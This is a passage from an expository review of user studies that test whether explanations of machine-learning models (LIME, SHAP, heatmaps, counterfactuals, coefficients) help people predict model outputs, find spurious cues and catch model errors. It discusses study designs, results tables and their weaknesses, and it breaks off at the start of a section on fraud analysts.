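Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they believed was the first counterfactual simulation test of machine learning models, alongside a forward test. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. Ten students came back for a second test with different data and a different explanation method. The analysis covers 39 tests and 2,166 answers. Some tests used single sentences from film reviews, which a neural network had classified as positive or negative. Others used records of individuals, for whom a neural network had predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

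Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME listed five words or facts with their weights, and Anchors gave a rule. The "decision boundary" method showed a series of edits leading from the original input to one with the opposite output. The "prototype" method showed the most similar typical case, along with the features that made it similar. These typical cases are part of a separate neural network that classifies inputs by their similarity to them, whereas the other methods are add-ons. The "composite" method combined the other four.

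In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw 16 or 32 cases, each with the true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the case, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then repeated the task when they could also see explanations of the original outputs. A program made the edits at random, changing one to three facts in a record or replacing a few words in a review with similar ones.

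The design combined four controls that earlier tests had lacked in whole or in part:

- The test cases were separate from the explained cases, which prevents leakage.
- The first round, without explanations, provided a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the cases, and in the counterfactual test half of the edits changed the output.
- Participants had to answer every question. If they can skip questions, a rule that covers very few cases looks excellent, because people answer only where it applies.

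The table gives accuracy in the first round and how much it changed in the second, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same answers by type of data and, separately, by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.7% ± 7.1 | 70.7% ± 7.0 | 69.7% ± 6.2 | 63.1% ± 7.9 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
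| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are clearly different from zero. LIME improved accuracy on income records by somewhere between 2 and 20 points, and prototypes improved it in the counterfactual test by between 1 and 18. Even these two results are uncertain, because with twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one would pass by chance on average if no explanation had any effect.

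The intervals are also wide enough that the study could have missed real benefits. There were only about four tests for each combination of method and data. For composite explanations in the counterfactual test, for example, the interval runs from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 17-point gain. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason, so it would be wrong to cite the study as proof that most explanations don't work.

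The composite explanations included LIME's, yet accuracy on income records rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for LIME alone. The extra material may have distracted people from the useful part, or LIME's own result may have been partly luck.

One of the film reviews helps show when an explanation is useful for predicting the effect of an edit. The model judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive. Among other changes, the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers", which meant much the same, and the output stayed positive. LIME had given a negative weight to "sucks" and positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept. With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

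The other review, which the model also classified as positive, was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the output flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants saw the explanations. LIME had given every word a tiny weight, so nothing suggested that the output would flip. The anchor rule was that the output is positive if the review contains "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit removed that word.

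Anchor rules don't help readers answer many what-if questions, because the changed input falls outside the rule. The rule for the refused loan applicant covered incomes of 40 or less with card usage above 50. Cutting usage to 45 or raising income to 60 takes the applicant outside it. The lender approves the applicant with the lower usage but still refuses the one with the higher income, and a reader couldn't predict this difference from the rule.

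The decision boundary method has a similar gap. Its gain in the counterfactual test was the smallest of the five, even though it shows an edit that flips the output. For the "bittersweet" review, it showed a different negative sentence, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet". Participants then had to decide whether the "teary" version resembled the "sappy" one in the ways that affected the model's output.

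The order of the rounds is a further weakness. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so learning effects could heavily bias the results. By the second round, participants had spent more time with the material and could reconsider each answer. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by using separate groups. They also see no purpose in showing participants the true answers, which may bias them.

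The results give some idea of how much the order mattered. In the forward test, the changes for the five methods averaged about zero, even though those participants also had a second attempt. Practice alone therefore probably added little there, unless tiredness cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test, all five changes were positive, with an average of about 6 points. That could be an effect of having the explanations on the screen or of practice at a less familiar task. Having a group repeat the test without explanations would have helped distinguish between the two. Researchers still use the two-round design, for instance to test language models' self-explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

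### Examples from near the boundary

What-if questions are hardest where the model is close to changing its output. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people understand LIME and SHAP in such cases. The 46 participants all had experience in machine learning or data science, though most had never used such explanation methods. A neural network sorted apartments in Boston into low, medium and high price from five inputs. The researchers labelled the inputs F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their knowledge of things like crime rates instead of on the explanations. Twenty-four participants saw only LIME explanations, and the other 22 saw only SHAP.

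Participants first studied three apartments that the model had classed as low-price, each with an explanation. They then answered questions about two more, such as how the value of F1 affected the probability of "low-price". The model's confidence was high for one of these two apartments and much lower for the other, which lay near the boundary with another class. Correct answers scored 2 points, wrong answers −1, and "I do not know" 0. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.2 on the high-confidence apartment to 5.6 on the borderline one. With LIME, it barely changed, from 5.4 to 6.0.

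Practice can't explain the drop with SHAP, because the borderline apartment came second and practice should have raised the score. But one apartment of each kind is weak evidence for a claim about boundaries, since something else about the second apartment may have made it harder.

In the next task, participants studied the explanation of one apartment from each price class, then predicted the model's output for two others, both of which the model had misclassified. They were right 42% of the time with LIME and 34% with SHAP, not far above chance with three classes. They then saw explanations of more apartments close to the boundary, including some that the model had misclassified and some that Jalali and colleagues call counterfactual samples. When they answered the same questions again, 65% of the LIME group's predictions and 52% of the SHAP group's were right.

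The improvement is large, and it makes sense that people learn more about a boundary from cases on both sides of it. But the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because participants answered the same questions about the same two apartments twice, in a fixed order, and no group saw the extra apartments without explanations. Seeing several of the model's mistakes may also have led people to suspect that the model was wrong about the test cases too. The recommendation to show people borderline and misclassified cases is plausible and easy to follow, but someone should test it with a proper comparison group.

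Participants' comments suggest some causes of confusion. LIME attached ranges to its inputs, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, and people couldn't see why the range differed between apartments of the same class. SHAP gave no ranges, and its users struggled to find the value at which an input began to raise a probability. The SHAP charts also changed scale from one case to the next, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution.

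### Whether ratings show that an explanation helps

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing what they can predict. Hase and Bansal checked whether people's ratings could replace a test. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" In the counterfactual test, the researchers could check each rating against the accuracy of the same person's prediction.

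Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship between an explanation's rating and accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects large enough to be useful. At 5 points per rating step, accuracy would be about 20 points higher with an explanation rated 6 than with one rated 2. Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown the absence of a link.

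The averages for each method also don't show clearly whether people predict better with the explanations they rate higher. On income records, LIME had the highest rating and the clearest gain. The composite explanations had the second-highest rating but almost no gain, and prototypes, which did best in the counterfactual test, had the lowest rating.

*Beyond Satisfaction* compared useful explanations with empty ones. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming US Social Security to receive the most money. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the right answer, which came from an online calculator. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, for example that filing at 70 pays this person the most in the long run. A third group instead saw "actionable" explanations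 with the answers, for example that the person will live a long time and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments.

In a test on ten new scenarios without explanations, people who had received actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had received placebic explanations and 2.9 for those who had received none. The advantage over placebic explanations was clear, but the advantage over no explanations was clear only in the bonus payments, which rewarded answers close to the right age. Yet the two groups given explanations rated their satisfaction with the computer agent that provided them within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

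This is good evidence that satisfaction scores can miss a real difference, but two of the three questions behind the score asked whether participants had enjoyed the agent or working with it. Three other questions asked whether the explanations had helped, and those results were too uncertain to tell whether the groups differed. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make fewer test errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to errors (−0.07). The study therefore makes a stronger case against asking people whether they liked an explanation than against asking whether it helped. Asking whether it helped is still a problem, because people who are doing well may credit the explanations for it.

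Other studies also find that ratings are at best a weak guide to accuracy. According to the literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), how explainable people find a system is strongly related to their trust in it but only modestly to their accuracy. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy curves, people's answers to five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with how well they predicted the AI (0.24 at most). People seem to form one general impression of an explanation and base all their ratings on it.

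Ratings can fall as understanding improves. In the credit-limit experiment by Xuan and colleagues, some participants had a SHAP chart and a chatbot that explained only the chart's limits. They rated the chart as less detailed than participants with the chart alone did, but they were 21 points better at recognising the questions it couldn't answer.

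## Naming the inputs that drove a prediction

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a neural network that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. Accuracy scores often don't reveal this kind of fault, because the test images contain the same markers as the training images. An explanation could reveal it if people can tell from the explanation what the model relied on. To test this, researchers ask participants to name the inputs that mattered and compare their answers with the inputs known to have mattered.

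A question about a single case can be too easy to show whether people know what the model relies on in general. The refused loan applicant has attributions of −10 for income and −20 for card usage, so anyone who can read the chart can name card usage as the main input. The lender also refuses a second applicant, who has an income of 20, card usage of 30 and a score of 18, but this applicant's attributions are −20 for income and 0 for card usage. Someone who concluded from the first chart that the lender refuses people for card usage would be wrong about the second applicant. To learn what a model relies on, people have to combine the explanations of many cases.

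### Where the right answer comes from

Researchers can't look up which inputs a large neural network relies on, so they set up experiments in which they know the answer in advance. Some use a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the loan formula does and turns the total into a probability. Its weights show how each input affects the prediction. But people may find such a model easier to understand than the ones that need explaining.

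Other studies plant a cue in real data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children in only one age group, then trained networks to predict the age group. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it appears with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to it.

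Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers came to rely on wind noise when detecting birds, but showed no sign of relying on clock sounds when detecting dogs. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly. They took pictures that the model *f* had not put in the cue's class *j*, added the cue, and counted how often the output switched to *j*:

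$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

A model was treated as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Many models would fall between these thresholds. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, the model got worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it.

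Researchers can also generate all the data themselves. They can then change one attribute of a picture, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. (When several inputs carry the same information, there may be no single key input to name.)

### Huskies and snow

The best-known test of this kind comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. (Colin and colleagues later used the same two animals in their prediction test.)

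The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

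After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25. Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned it, and the majority view was used. Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow had listed other possibilities.

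No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from having a second look, though that alone seems unlikely to have led 13 more people to mention snow. A bigger limitation is that the case was easy. The classifier had only two classes and one obvious fault, nearly half the students suspected snow without help, and the explanations clearly showed it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to repair a model. Their text classifier labeled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, relying partly on author names and header details that wouldn't help on other texts. Over three rounds, online workers with no expertise in machine learning marked words in the explanations that they thought should not count, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy improved on a separate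 set of websites. But here, too, no comparison group did the task without explanations.

### What heatmaps lead people to notice

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested a harder case, a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. The 64 participants looked at 14 pictures and answered questions about cats for seven of them and horses for the other seven. For each picture, they listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to, then predicted whether it would report the animal. They could see 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these 12 examples, but never of the test picture.

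Heatmaps strongly affected what people noticed. The researchers divided the features that participants named into parts a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general properties, such as colour, background or image quality. Markable parts made up 83.9% of the features named by people with heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people without. The share of correct predictions rose much less, from 55.1% to 60.7%, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

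The 83.9% reflects the kinds of feature people mentioned, whether or not the network used them. Alqaraawi and colleagues had no independent record of what the network relied on, so they didn't check whether the answers were true. They warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which can matter but have no location to highlight. People with heatmaps also mentioned the background less often, so if the network was using it, their answers were less accurate.

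The prediction scores are also less impressive than they look. The network labeled 10 of the 14 test pictures as containing the animal, including false alarms, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could have picked up this tendency from the examples, where the network gave that label to 9 of every 12 pictures. Instead, in 67% of cases they predicted that the network would be right, when it was right in only 43%.

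Even someone who correctly concludes that the network relies on legs may predict its answers badly, because a heatmap of one picture doesn't show whether the network would recognise legs from another angle.

### Animals made of blocks

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran the most careful of these tests. They invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards, but in a narrow middle range the legs don't show which animal it is. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so that colour would help a neural network tell them apart. They also made most of the clear-cut Peekies from cubic blocks and most of the clear-cut Stretchies from round ones. The background colour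 and the animal's posture were unrelated to its class.

Sixt and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time to see which ones the trained network used. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of its outputs, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the posture, by rotating or bending the animal, flipped about 3.5%. They counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, because changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes in posture pushed it either way at random. That distinction is reasonable, but a participant could also reasonably have called posture relevant, because it flipped almost as many outputs as shape.

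In the main study, 240 people watched three tutorial videos, passed quizzes on them and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers kept 192 of them after reading their written reasons. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **A sorted grid**, the baseline, showed 50 pictures in five columns, from those the network was most certain were Peekies to those it was most certain were Stretchies. It contained no explanation beyond the outputs.
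- **Counterfactuals** showed rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed in whatever way moved the network's output from one class to the other.
- **Concepts** showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions. A program had found these groups by looking for recurring patterns inside the network.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
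| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| **Average** | | **81%** | **85%** | **32%** |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do statistically significantly better than the sorted grid. They helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid, but they also led more people to think that the background mattered. This was due to a flaw in the pictures, in which the background shifted slightly as the animal changed. Of the 21 people who noticed the shift, 12 took it as evidence.

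People who saw concepts scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the display must have misled them. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which was equally consistent with legs, colour or shape being the relevant feature.

Some people ruled out colour because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, as if a model could use only cues that hold every time. Most of them missed the colour bias, whichever display they had. A sentence in the instructions explaining that a model can use cues that have exceptions might correct this reasoning, while a better picture might not.

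### Cues nobody suspects

The questions in Sixt and colleagues' test named the attributes, so participants only had to judge each one. An engineer checking a new model doesn't have a list of attributes to judge. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who isn't looking for it.

They first ran tests without participants, using the hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues. Heatmaps marked the tag well when the model relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. For the blur, it was at most 0.21. But the heatmaps also tended to mark the tag when the model was not using it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise found that explanations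 highlight what stands out in an input more than what is informative for the task.

In the next experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend each dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers had told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

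| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: biased model | Told: normal model | Told: biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only people who rejected the biased model were those who knew about the possible cues and had concept scores. These scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept, but the user has to choose which concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for cues the user doesn't already suspect.

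That is a little harsher than the ratings suggest. Among people who had not been told, those with heatmaps or concept scores rated the biased model a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. The people with explanations may have sensed a problem without being sure enough to reject the model. A lenient rating also doesn't prove that someone missed the cue, because in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

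*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the cue is unknown. But such a comparison measures whether the explanations contain the information, and people may not find it.

*When more precision is worse* (2026) tested whether people object to irrelevant features when an explanation lists them. When an AI used irrelevant background features as well as relevant ones, participants didn't seem to recognise this as a fault, though they didn't reward it either. So even a complete list of the features a model uses may not be enough unless people know which ones should worry them.

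Two recent tools search for cues automatically. They address the problem Adebayo and colleagues identified, that people have to think of a cue before they can check it. *UNMASK* (2026) screens cues that a text classifier might be using. It looks at texts where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier still gives the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent, *UNMASK* then tests the cue with edited texts. *UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what an image classifier responds to, without access to its training data or inner workings. For one classifier's "baseball player" class, signs of outdoor sports in general outweighed anything specific to baseball. Experiments would still have to show that people given such a list of cues draw the right conclusions from it.

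### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also name inputs confidently on the basis of explanations that don't support their answers. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Participants played private lenders and explored a table of 16 loan requests. Each request had a predicted risk of default, and colours showed the SHAP value of each input. Participants could also load new requests and try out invented ones. The model used seven inputs and was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online.

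Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. The online group rated themselves 4.33 on average before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. Writing down how the model worked and taking a test barely changed the average, but it fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results. In the moderated group, the average had already fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote the description, and it ended at 3.73.

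The test had eight questions, six about the predicted risk of a request and two about which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the online group answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

These people clearly overrated their understanding, but SHAP was not the main cause. The online group's rating was already above 4 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations added less than half a point. People would also be expected to lower their ratings after learning that they got most of a test wrong. The moderated group's drop after writing is better evidence of an illusion, because nobody had yet told them how they were doing.

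Six participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how the mistakes arose. They generalized from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked other inputs that had contributed. Some assumed that an input, such as the number of dependents, always pushes the risk in one direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

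Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured over-reading directly. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four explanations of simple models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart of each input's overall importance to the model showed whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

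| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement |
|---|---|
| Plot of the output as two inputs vary | 85% |
| Chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The full model | 50% |

Of the four explanations, people did best on the open statements with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell. Many assumed that the inputs an explanation mentioned must be the most important ones. In the loan example, someone might hear that card usage of 50% would have got the loan approved and conclude that card usage mattered more than income. With the importance chart and the full model, people who wrongly judged the open statements true or false were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell.

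Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. The ranking of the four explanations is less certain than the finding that people over-interpret them, because the study tested each explanation with only one kind of open statement, and some kinds may have been more tempting than others. People may also have answered from what they knew about health rather than from the explanation.

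### Whether better displays or training would help

The poor results might be due to clumsy displays, untrained participants or unfair tasks rather than the methods themselves. Displays certainly matter. In Sixt and colleagues' study, faint shifts in background misled people, a fault that engineers could fix. A lack of basic training is a less convincing explanation there, because everyone had watched the videos and passed the quizzes, and people shown concepts still did worse than guessing. More specific teaching can help. In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, a chatbot helped people by telling them what a SHAP chart leaves out.

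Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, show how much a display can add to the name of an input. They trained logistic regressions to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, then picked words whose role in the model is counterintuitive. "Problems" points to a positive review because buyers write that they had no more problems. "Fit" points to a negative one because people mention it when a product doesn't fit. The 300 participants judged which way such words pushed the model, and those who saw only the word got half right, the same as guessing.

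A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made people more accurate. But the chart nearly gave them the answer, and they had trouble describing when someone would use the word that way. They also didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy than people without the chart did. People did best when they saw the chart with either example reviews or common phrases, such as "without any problems". They were more accurate and found the explanations more helpful, though they were no more confident in their answers. Those who saw the chart with phrases were also better at describing when a reviewer would use the word that way.

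## Spotting the model's wrong outputs

A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions has to work out which ones to overrule. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people a case and the model's output, with or without an explanation, and ask for their own final answer. Participants can accept, correct or reject the output. The researchers score these answers against the truth, not the model's output.

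### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. The officer's results might look like this:

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| With explanations | 78 | 1 | 79 |

With explanations, the officer makes one more correct decision, but only because he or she accepts almost every output. The officer catches one of the model's mistakes instead of six. Accepting every output without opening a file would give 80 correct decisions. When a model is more accurate than the people checking it, anything that makes them agree with it more often can look like an improvement.

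Separate scores for right and wrong outputs reveal the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use the term over-reliance for accepting a wrong output and under-reliance for failing to accept a right one:

$$\text{over-reliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{output wrong}) \qquad \text{under-reliance} = P(\text{not accept} \mid \text{output right})$$

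In the example, explanations cut under-reliance from 10% to 2.5% but raise over-reliance from 70% to 95%. These figures should also be compared with the rates expected from guessing. Someone who picks at random will agree with a wrong output half the time when there are two possible answers, and a quarter of the time when there are four. When the model outputs a number, such as a price, researchers measure how far people move away from the model's figure when it is badly off.

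An experiment on meals shows how much an overall score can hide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right for three in four. For the 65 people who saw explanations, each recommendation came with either photographs of four plates that the AI treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. They all saw one kind of explanation and then the other.

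People were about equally accurate overall with photographs and with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with lists. But when it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists. A photograph could make a mistake obvious, for instance when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Buçinca and colleagues don't break down accuracy this way for people who saw recommendations without explanations, so it is unclear whether the photographs helped people catch errors or the lists stopped them from doing so.

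### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. The two-input version was

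$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The eight-input version kept these numbers and added terms for the other six facts. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, which were the same for both versions on every apartment but one. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

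The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then worked through twelve more. In the groups with a model, people first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the sale price. This gave two measures for each apartment:

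$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Here *m* is the model's prediction, *uₘ* is the participant's guess at that prediction, and *uₐ* is the participant's estimate of the actual price. Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, and a small deviation on those was good because the model was more accurate than the participants.

People predicted the outputs of the two-input model with visible coefficients better than those of any other version. People who saw eight coefficients made larger errors in predicting the model's outputs than the other groups.

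Yet people's estimates differed as much from the visible two-input model's predictions as from the hidden eight-input model's. They reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one.

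The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which usually rise together, and simply adds $350,000 for each bathroom:

$$350{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 726 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's resulting prediction of $1.5 million than people who couldn't. The published test results imply a small average difference of about $37,000. A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to match typical US home prices. The effect appeared again, with a difference of about $7,000 on a prediction of roughly $150,000.

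The apartment doesn't exist, so nobody knows its true price, and calling the prediction a mistake is a judgement. That judgement is reasonable because people without a model gave lower prices, and the two-input model overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms by $541,000. For that real apartment, the evidence on showing people the model's coefficients is mixed. People who saw them gave less accurate prices in both experiments, but their prices weren't significantly closer to the model's.

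The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's prediction next to their own first estimate, and could revise it. This let the researchers calculate a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

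where *u₁* and *u₂* are the first and final estimates. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. It was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. It also made no difference whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert. People who saw coefficients were now as good as the others at correcting the prices of the unusual apartments.

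Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. First, the coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms, and pricing it first makes them look at its details. Second, people in the earlier experiments gave their own estimates right after guessing what the model would predict. Those who could see the formula guessed high, and that guess may have pulled up their own estimates.

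To separate these explanations, the fourth experiment didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction and used only the two-input model. It had 800 participants and two invented apartments, the one above and an even odder one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the model's coefficients again stayed closer to its inflated prices, so the guess wasn't necessary for the effect. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

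These results fit the idea that coefficients distract people, but they could also arise because people adopt the model's formula as their own way of pricing apartments. This apparently happened in a pilot for the third experiment, where people who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments gave estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing them. Someone who believes that a bathroom is worth $350,000 has little reason to find $1.5 million strange. A warning would help such a person too, by telling them that the usual rule might not apply.

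Either way, the warning is practical only if a program can identify unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to do this. They also suggest hiding coefficients until the user asks for them and having people make their own estimate first. Making an estimate first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see or use the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing led people to accept fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones.

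### Fraud analysts at work

The apartment experiments used members of the public on a made-up task. Two studies instead tested professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk, and the analysts review those with inconclusive scores. The same three analysts took part in both studies.

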